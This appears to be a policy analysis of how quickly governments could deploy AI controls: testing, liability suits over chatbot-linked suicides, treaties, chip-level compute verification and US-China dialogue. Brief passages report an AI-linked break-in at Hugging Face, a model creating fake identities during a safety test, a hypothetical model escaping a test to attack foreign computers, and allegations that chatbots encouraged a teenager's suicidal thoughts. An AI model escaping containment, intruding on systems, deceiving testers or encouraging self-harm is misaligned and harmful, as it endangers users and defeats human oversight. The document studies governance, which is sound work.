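A government without a testing institute needs about a year of warning. The American institute reached its first agreements with developers in August 2024 and published its first pre-release test results that November, almost 13 months after Biden's order. If companies refused to cooperate, a government would also need a statute. California's law took 12 months to apply and New York's took 22. The government could build the institute while the legislature worked on the statute, so compulsory testing would take roughly one to two years.

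If the warning period began with METR's assessment and the danger arrives at the end of 2027, a country that already has an institute could repeat the whole American sequence and finish its first review by the end of March 2027, nine months before the danger. A country starting from nothing would get its first results in late November 2027, about five weeks before. Neither could block a release after a bad result without a binding power such as licensing, which takes longer to set up than testing.

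## Liability for harm

Liability doesn't need an evaluator or a licence. Courts can already hear claims about AI under general rules on negligence and defective products, so liability takes almost no time to set up, and most of the delay comes after the harm.

Liability can begin to deter harm as soon as companies expect lawsuits, possibly before anyone gets hurt. Compensation and precedent take years because they require an injury, a lawsuit and a judgment.

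### From injury to final ruling

In Florida and California, where the two best-known chatbot cases began, a family generally has two years to sue over a death. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every allegation is true. If the judge refuses, each side has to hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses. If the parties don't settle, the case then goes to trial, and the loser can appeal.

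U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* gives a median of 15.6 months from filing to resolution for the 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025. The 1,462 cases (0.4 percent) that ended during a trial took a median of 30.7 months. An appeal commonly adds about a year. If a victim sues eight months after an injury and the case goes through trial and appeal at these speeds, the final ruling comes a little over four years after the injury.

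Some cases take longer. Walter Huang died in March 2018 after his Tesla steered into a highway barrier while on Autopilot. The law professor Gregory Dickinson recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* that Huang's family blamed the car's design and Tesla blamed the driver. Tesla settled in April 2024, just before the trial, so six years passed without a ruling on who was right.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

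| Stage | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Family sues | October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| Company announces new safeguards | December 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| First major order | 21 May 2025: judge lets most claims proceed | 3 February 2026: judge joins the case to 11 others and pauses them all |
| Latest stage | 7 January 2026: companies agree to settle | August 2026: judge approves the plaintiffs' lead lawyers |

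Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by an organisation that represented her, calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

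In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that a chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The defendants had argued that the app was a service, which would have exempted it from product liability. The judge also found that the developer owed users a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the developer could control. For this finding, she relied on a 1992 Florida ruling against a power company.

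The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Tech Justice Law describes this as a conclusion that chatbot output is not speech, which is stronger than what she wrote.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The companies agreed to settle the case just over 22 months after Sewell's death, along with related suits from Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms are secret. Other courts can cite the May 2025 ruling but don't have to follow it. Without a settlement, a jury trial would probably have started in early 2027, since the median time from filing to the start of a jury trial in that court is 27.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*. Companies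 have the most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so the strongest claims may be the least likely to produce a precedent.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI about four months after he died at 16, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. The Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) combined their case with 11 others and paused all of them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it. Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs had argued that appeal courts had issued hardly any rulings on chatbot harms, and that separate courts might contradict one another. One ruling may now settle a question for dozens of families, but the Raines have to wait while the court organises the other claims.

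That process was still at an early stage in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that lawyers told the judge in July that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. In the latest step in the table, almost a year after the Raines sued, the court was choosing which lawyers would run the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

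State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states cite the break-in at Hugging Face, which had become public only three months earlier. Litigation over loss of control has therefore started quickly, though a final ruling is probably years away.

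### Deterrence before a judgment

Both companies reacted long before any court could order them to pay. Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*. This was about two months after Garcia sued and five months before the judge's first major ruling. The company later banned users under 18 from open-ended chat. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

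Lawsuits probably explain only part of these changes, because the deaths also brought bad publicity and attention from Congress. The changes also came after the deaths. Adam Raine died about six months after Garcia sued Character.AI. If his parents' allegations are correct, that lawsuit had not made OpenAI careful enough.

The financial incentive to take care depends on what a company expects to pay and when. The present value of its expected liability is

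*p* × min(*D*, *A*) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ,

where *p* is the chance of a judgment against it, *D* the damage, *A* the company's assets, *r* its annual discount rate and *t* the delay in years. The smaller of *D* and *A* appears because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and any such disaster leads to a judgment against the developer. The developer has assets of $20 billion, discounts at 10 percent a year and would pay after six years, about as long as the Huang case lasted. Its expected payment is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million, which has a present value of about $113 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer bears about 11 cents for every dollar of harm it expects to cause.

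A $200 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only about $56 million in expected liability. A company that cared only about lawsuits would not pay for it.

| Change to the example | Present value of expected liability |
|---|---|
| None | $113 million |
| Only half of such disasters lead to a judgment | $56 million |
| Courts take two years instead of six | $165 million |
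| The developer has $100 billion | $564 million |

Speeding up the courts would help much less than ensuring that developers have more money to pay damages. A leading developer may be worth far more than $20 billion before a disaster, but much of that value would disappear afterwards, when victims tried to collect damages.

Liability works better for harms a company can afford to pay for. If the damage were $1 billion and everything else stayed the same, the developer would bear 56 cents per dollar of expected harm. If a disaster destroyed the courts, there would be no judgment, so *p* would be zero. The formula also leaves out reputation, criminal penalties and most AI company leaders' desire to avoid causing deaths.

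Misuse lowers *p* because a developer can blame the criminal. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

### Punitive damages, insurance and strict liability

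The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. Courts would award punitive damages for near misses, in which a model did limited harm but could easily have done far more. The award would reflect the larger risk, even if nobody at the developer had acted maliciously or recklessly.

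In the example, the possible damage exceeds the developer's assets by $80 billion, which leaves $800 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, for which a court would award $4 billion in punitive damages. The developer can afford that award, so its expected payments rise by $800 million. Discounted over the six-year delay, this adds about $452 million to the present value of its liability, bringing the total to about $564 million, the same as if the developer could have paid for the whole disaster.

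American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's approach. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, the $4 billion award would be 400 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's approach. A jury would also have to estimate the 1 percent and the 20 percent, and experts disagree widely about such numbers.

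The proposal also depends on a plaintiff with a real injury. Hugging Face might have a claim over the break-in. But the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of real-world harm when Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test, so probably nobody could sue over that, even though such incidents may be the earliest warnings.

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims. It would also make developers pay before anyone has sued, because premiums are due every year. If the law required $50 billion of cover against the 1 percent risk, the expected payout would be $500 million, and the premiums would have to reflect it. Insurers can refuse cover, charge less for better security, and revise their terms at each renewal without new legislation.

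The nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Reactor operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, less than a sixth of the damage in the example, and the act limits what victims can claim beyond that. AI is harder to insure because there are few past losses to base premiums on. One flaw in a popular model could also injure thousands of customers at once, whereas insurers rely on most policyholders not claiming in the same year.

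Dickinson suggests that insurance bought by potential victims is the most efficient way to cover accidents that are nobody's fault. Ordinary health or car insurance would pay many victims sooner than a lawsuit would. But it gives the developer no reason to be careful unless the insurer can recover the money from the developer.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness, which raises *p*. If plaintiffs could prove negligence in only a third of the disasters in the example, negligence liability would have a present value of $38 million, compared with $113 million under strict liability. Product liability is already partly strict. But Dickinson explains that an American plaintiff who claims a design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That is hard when the error comes from a neural network's weights and no engineer can point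 to a particular mistake.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects that courts see the people AI harms but not those it helps, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. JURIST quotes him calling such liability an "epistemological arrogance". His objection is strongest for products such as medical AI, whose benefits go mostly to patients while the developer would pay for every injury. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, where the developer in the example pays far too little. Strict liability doesn't enable a company to pay damages that exceed its assets, so it would need to come with insurance or punitive damages.

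### The European directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to AI by explicitly treating software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

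The directive leaves some large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not sue under it. A developer can usually escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may protect it against claims over a new capability. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

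The European Commission proposed the revision on 28 September 2022, so it took just over 50 months to apply. It covers only products that companies put on the market after it applies. If the first cases take four years, the first final rulings will arrive around the end of 2030. The directive it replaces dates from 1985 and has lasted about 41 years. The old directive's main weakness for AI was that lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

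On the same day in 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It could have helped people with losses outside the product rules, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory system. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still fall under the separate laws of the 27 member states.

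### Dickinson's case for relying on courts

Dickinson thinks legislators should mostly leave new technology to the courts. He says people have repeatedly marveled at an invention, then feared it, then passed laws that soon looked foolish. Early American elevator laws, for example, specified the strength of ropes, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He argues that such laws entrench established companies, and that legislators cannot know enough about a changing technology to write good rules for it.

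General legal principles last much longer. In 1837 an English court was already applying the standard of ordinary prudence to a man whose badly stacked hay caught fire. Dickinson thinks defamation law can cover false statements by a chatbot because it has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court allowed a libel claim over a phone book that printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "gear".

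He accepts that AI sometimes makes fault hard to identify, but argues that courts already have ways to deal with this. They can infer carelessness when an accident would not ordinarily happen without it. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a judge let claims proceed in 2013 even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug. Another option, from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, is to call an AI reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AIs doing the same task.

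Diamantis's test would tighten by itself as AI improved. Suppose human drivers cause ten injuries per million trips and AI drivers average four. When people make 90 percent of the trips, the overall average is 9.4, so an AI that causes five injuries passes. When AI makes 90 percent of the trips, the average falls to 4.6 and the same AI fails. Regulators would not have to update a number, which is a clear advantage over a compute threshold. But the test needs a task that people and AIs perform often enough to have an accident rate, so it is of little use for a disaster that has never happened.

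The *Garcia* ruling supports Dickinson's view that courts can adapt. Within seven months of the lawsuit, a judge had applied old rules about products and foreseeable risks to a chatbot, without a new statute. The ruling also shows that adaptation is uneven. The judge noted that courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products, and because the case settled, no appeal in it will resolve the question for chatbots.

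Courts adapt by deciding a series of cases, so liability suits harms that are frequent, limited and visible. It is much weaker against harm that is fast and irreversible. If a developer releases a new model every three months and a case takes 28 months to reach a jury, nine newer models will be out when the trial starts. For a stolen model or an engineered disease, the first case might arise from the catastrophe itself. Even if a smaller incident had prompted a suit on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic, a jury trial at the Florida court's median pace would begin in March 2029, 14 months too late if the danger arrives at the end of 2027.

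The 1838 steamboat act is a small historical test of this approach. It treated a boiler explosion as evidence of negligence, an inference much like the one Dickinson recommends, and Langlois and colleagues found that the act had no statistically significant effect on explosions. Its inspections were also weak, so the effect of the negligence rule can't be isolated. But the result gives little reason to expect that making lawsuits easier would be enough.

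Dickinson's warnings about detailed rules apply less to a law that requires large developers to carry insurance. Such a law would not specify how to build a model, and it would leave courts to decide what counts as careless. California's SB 53 took 12 months to pass and take effect. If an insurance law took as long, and legislators introduced it when METR published its assessment, it would take effect less than two months before the end of 2027. Some of the benefit could come earlier, because developers would have to show insurers their safety measures to get cover before the deadline.

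## International agreements and their verification

A country can require a licence, a test or insurance for any model that companies sell to its residents, but it cannot impose these requirements on a model that a rival government trains and keeps to itself. Controlling such a model takes an agreement between countries. A full treaty usually needs more warning than a domestic law, though governments have set up some looser arrangements in days or weeks.

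### From agenda to enforcement

The first step toward a treaty is getting the problem onto governments' agenda, which can take as long as the talks themselves. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Formal talks opened four and a half years later.

Negotiators settle a text and governments sign it. Most treaties bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them, which means approving them under their own constitutions. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to ratification. Set-up time for a treaty therefore covers negotiation, signature and ratification.

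Verification needs inspectors, equipment and agreed procedures, which countries can prepare while they wait for ratifications. After countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, a preparatory commission spent four years hiring and training staff, and inspections began within weeks of the treaty taking effect.

The members of an international agreement have to enforce it themselves, because no world court has the power to force a country to comply, and this can take years. The Syrian air force dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, but the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021.

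### Five treaties

| Treaty | Talks begin | Signed | In force | Months from talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 59 (3 from the final talks in Moscow) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first American draft) | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 205 |
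| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 25 |
| New START | April 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 22 |

The test ban talks stalled for years over inspections. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit Soviet territory to tell underground tests from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering three at most. The leaders then dropped underground tests from the treaty. Each country could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days, and the ban took effect 87 days after the meeting began. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and both sides continued them for decades.

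Negotiators quickly completed New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, because they could borrow definitions and inspection procedures from the 1991 START treaty. Inspections began two months after the treaty took effect and continued for nine years, until the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. They had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026, after 15 years.

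The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had several advantages. Governments had already agreed a general convention in 1985 that provided for later protocols. A few companies made most of the chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Members first promised to halve their use of five chemicals, and 18 months after the protocol took effect they agreed to phase them out. Members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already listed, without another round of ratification. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to revise a compute threshold.

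The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years, partly because it covers a whole industry and lets inspectors visit sites that members have not declared. The Soviet Union resisted such inspections until 1987. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the danger of doing without them. Its inspectors mostly visited declared sites, and they learned only after the 1991 Gulf War the extent of the nuclear programme that Iraq, a member, had hidden elsewhere.

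Like the list of American cases, this list leaves out the failures. For example, a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

### What an AI agreement would have to verify

An agreement to limit training needs much more verification than an agreement to report incidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that favours halting frontier development, has proposed an agreement whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². They would also register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023.

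To verify an agreement limiting AI training, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, what they are computing and whether a member is hiding others. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that inspectors would also have to monitor research, because better training methods would soon make any fixed limit obsolete. He suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This monitoring would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves.

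*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict chip use. The table below shows some of the ratings.

| What a government wants to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Electricity use and heat | Available now, though it can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| What a declared data centre contains | Physical inspection | Available now |
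| Whether a job is AI training | Software that classifies jobs by power use and data traffic | Available now if the operator cooperates |
| Where a particular chip is | Timing its replies to distant servers | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| How many operations a chip has performed | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Whether a developer trained a model as declared | Records saved during training, which inspectors partly rerun | Needs research and development |
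| Whether every party has approved a training run | Chips that start only with all parties' digital signatures | Speculative |

Physical inspection is the only one of Ansari's six verification methods that governments could use today. Most of the other available tools help a government supervise companies on its own territory, but are much less useful to a government that doesn't trust the other parties to an agreement.

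Some of the available methods are also less reliable than their reported accuracy suggests. In tests with cooperative operators, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training, and the software classifies training and other jobs correctly 95 percent of the time. It will flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten will be undeclared training. Inspectors would have to investigate all 59, and an operator trying to deceive them could disguise the ten training jobs.

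Location checks are more promising. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

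### Chips that count their own operations

Meters on chips would let a country prove how much computing it had done without showing inspectors its models. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about four years after that. If work started in January 2027, the meters would be widespread five and a half to eight years later, between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

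That may be too late to get chipmakers to build them in. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, make nearly all advanced chips, so a few governments could require a meter in every one. Ansari expects this leverage to end between 2032 and 2036, as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models on scattered hardware.

The meters wouldn't have to be tamper-proof. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would cost too much, and inspectors could check a sample for signs of tampering. Ansari worries more about someone inserting a weakness during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

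Some designs go further and let an outside authority switch a chip off. Countries that import chips would be reluctant to give the United States that power over their economies. A switch that needed several governments' approval would be fairer, but nobody has worked out in detail how it would operate.

A complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of AI development. Barnett points out that, as a last resort, countries could disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was off. Inspectors could do this now, without any new chips. But the country would lose all the services those chips had been running, so governments would probably accept this only in an emergency. To keep using existing models while limiting the training of new ones, they would need the verification methods still in development.

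### Training spread over many sites

These methods rely on frontier training happening in large data centres. New techniques let groups of chips in different places train the same model while exchanging much less data than before. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated how much compute a developer could use for training if each of its sites were too small to need registration, even under MIRI's strict proposal. He concluded that such a developer could exceed every compute threshold that governments have adopted and every proposed threshold he found.

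The exact figures are uncertain because Rahman had to extrapolate a long way. The largest published run of this kind used roughly a hundredth of the computation he thinks feasible. But even inefficient training can get around a threshold if a developer is willing to pay more.

Rahman thinks governments could still detect such a project by combining a register of chips with whistleblower programmes, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Spreading out the training wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips, and a large number of missing chips is easy to notice with a register. He recommends registering sites by their chips' memory as well as speed.

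Inspectors are also more likely to learn of a secret project the longer it runs. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance each month that an employee, supplier or neighbour reports it. The chance of discovery is then 26 percent over six months and 71 percent over two years. These measures work best against a company hiding from its own government. A government running the project itself can classify the work, imprison whistleblowers and leave its own chips off the register. Other countries would then depend on inspections and spies, as they did during the Cold War.

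### The closing window

Barnett's main argument is that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Restraint is therefore practical only before somebody trains the dangerous model. Afterwards, governments would have to watch every small group of chips that could run a copy.

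He describes 15 ways governments could lose this option. He rates four as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and countries' refusal to accept inspections. He rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Developers make many copies of a model's weights during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

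Better methods could make it possible to train a dangerous capability on very few chips before chip meters are in widespread use. Suppose the training takes 100,000 chips today, and the compute it needs falls sixfold a year. In just under five years, 16 of the same chips, the limit for registration in MIRI's proposal, could do it in the same time. The fastest estimate for getting meters into widespread use is five and a half years. If the compute falls only threefold a year, governments have about eight years, the same as the slowest estimate.

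Nobody can say in advance when any of these losses will become final, so Barnett wants governments to act early. He recommends that they locate existing chips, keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring and require AI companies to report what their models can do. These measures would not stop development, and he considers their burden relatively small compared with losing the option altogether.

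Barnett's point about copies is hard to answer, and it applies to every later attempt at control. His view of the drawbacks is more debatable. He would discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would make those companies even more powerful. Ansari attributes to Mueller the sceptical view that AI is just distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. If that is right, it has long been too late for control, and governments should put their effort into defences. This view seems too pessimistic for the next few years, because most computing power for AI is still in large data centres that are visible from space.

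### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the countries whose agreement matters most, and they took small steps toward cooperation on AI in September 2026. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing shared AI risks with China in talks that weekend. By 25 September, when President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

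The United States and China vowed greater cooperation on AI in separate statements. The White House referred to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council referred to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Their summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

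The channel could still be valuable, although it doesn't stop either country from training models. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, the Chinese government might take it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt message could prevent retaliation. One government could also warn the other of a danger months before the other would have discovered it.

An alert channel also needs someone to answer it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 17 November, 53 days after the announcement, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two countries' existing military lines are a discouraging precedent. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from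 his American counterpart.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as covering only major military operations. A drone that picks its own target may break the broad version but comply with the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

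A broader deal looks unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

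Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the incident channel and calls for coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. He runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. The controls help verification by keeping chips in fewer places, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips. An agreement that relied on meters in American-designed chips would then miss the Chinese ones. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

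### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement. The closest they have come is the understanding about military decisions, which involves only two countries.

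The deadline gave governments 15 months, which was realistic for a joint declaration but not for a treaty with inspections. New START took 22 months, even with an earlier treaty to copy. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is binding on countries that ratify it, opened for signature 29 months after its drafting committee first met in April 2022. It leaves out national defence, where agreement would have been hardest.

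The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, uses a much later year in the title of *AI 2040: Plan A*. A later date changes which agreements are practical. If work on chip meters started in January 2027 and took the full eight years, countries would still have five years of verified limits before 2040. But something would have to hold development back until the meters were ready, and only the cruder methods could verify that restraint.

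### Hotlines, declarations and small beginnings

Governments have often settled for something less than a full treaty when they were in a hurry.

| Form | Example | How long it took | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel declarations | American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | 8 days between the two announcements | No agreed inspections |
| Interim deal | Limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 2013–14 | 8 weeks from agreement to the first limits | Inspectors already working in Iran |
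| Hotline | Washington to Moscow, 1963 | 10 weeks from signature, 10 months from the Cuban missile crisis | Nothing to check |
| Narrow treaty | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months from the Moscow talks | Each country's own instruments |

Parallel declarations are the fastest kind of international agreement because nobody has to negotiate a text. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises eight days later. The United States finished its withdrawals by July 1992. There were no inspections, so outsiders could never be sure how fully Moscow kept its promises.

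Pauses are the easiest agreements to abandon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests it had prepared in secret. The Americans knew at once, because a nuclear explosion is easy to detect. A government that secretly resumed training an AI model might go unnoticed for months and gain a lead its rival couldn't close.

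The Iran deal shows that verification can also be quick if the inspectors and their methods already exist. It started with a temporary freeze on the most worrying work, which gave negotiators time to reach the fuller agreement of July 2015. President Obama saved time by not submitting that agreement to the Senate as a treaty, but this also made it easy for President Trump to withdraw in May 2018.

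Ansari recommends a similar progression for AI, from domestic rules to agreements between two countries and then to a treaty for all countries, and compares this to nuclear arms control. The history of nuclear arms control was less orderly, since the first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles came in 1972, four years after countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The practical case for starting with two countries is stronger than the historical one, because the United States and China develop most of the leading models and could bring many of their allies along.

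A first agreement between the two governments could use methods that exist now. Barnett suggests that they tell each other where their main AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Each could check the locations against satellite images and electricity use before allowing any inspectors in. The capability reports would be harder to check, but they would help both governments recognise a danger earlier. If they later agreed to limit training, they could start with the largest data centres and include smaller ones as their verification methods improved.

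Such an agreement would not cover hidden sites at first. This gap is serious but perhaps tolerable, because a government that cheated would have to use smaller or scattered groups of chips, which would probably slow it down. The agreement would also do little about misuse of open-weight models.

If the danger is close, there is too little time for most of the stronger options. Suppose once more that the warning began with METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 and the danger arrives at the end of 2027. If Trump and Xi opened treaty talks at the G20 summit in mid-December and matched the pace of New START, the treaty would take effect in October 2028, more than nine months late. Even that pace is optimistic, because the negotiators would have no earlier AI treaty to build on. A hotline or a pair of declarations could be in place within the 14 months, as could inspections of the largest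 declared data centres if both presidents wanted them. An agreement that relied on chip meters would be ready in time only if the danger arrived in 2032 or later.

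## Standby powers and limits on the speed of development

A licensing agency, a full treaty and chips that count their own operations would all come too late for a danger that arrives at the end of 2027. Governments can make slow instruments like these more useful by doing most of the set-up before the warning comes, or by slowing AI development to increase the warning time.

### Preparing before the warning

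In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argue that governments should avoid strict regulation for now but quickly build the staff, information channels and legal authority to regulate later. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, and that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary. They also assume that building the capacity to govern it takes years, so governments can't wait until such AI exists.

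Governments can introduce reporting duties early with little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's 2023 executive order would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. State laws now require developers to publish some safety information, but only a confidential report can include trade secrets. Winter and Bullock would later add audits, and would protect any employee who reports a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 limits its protection against retaliation to staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks.

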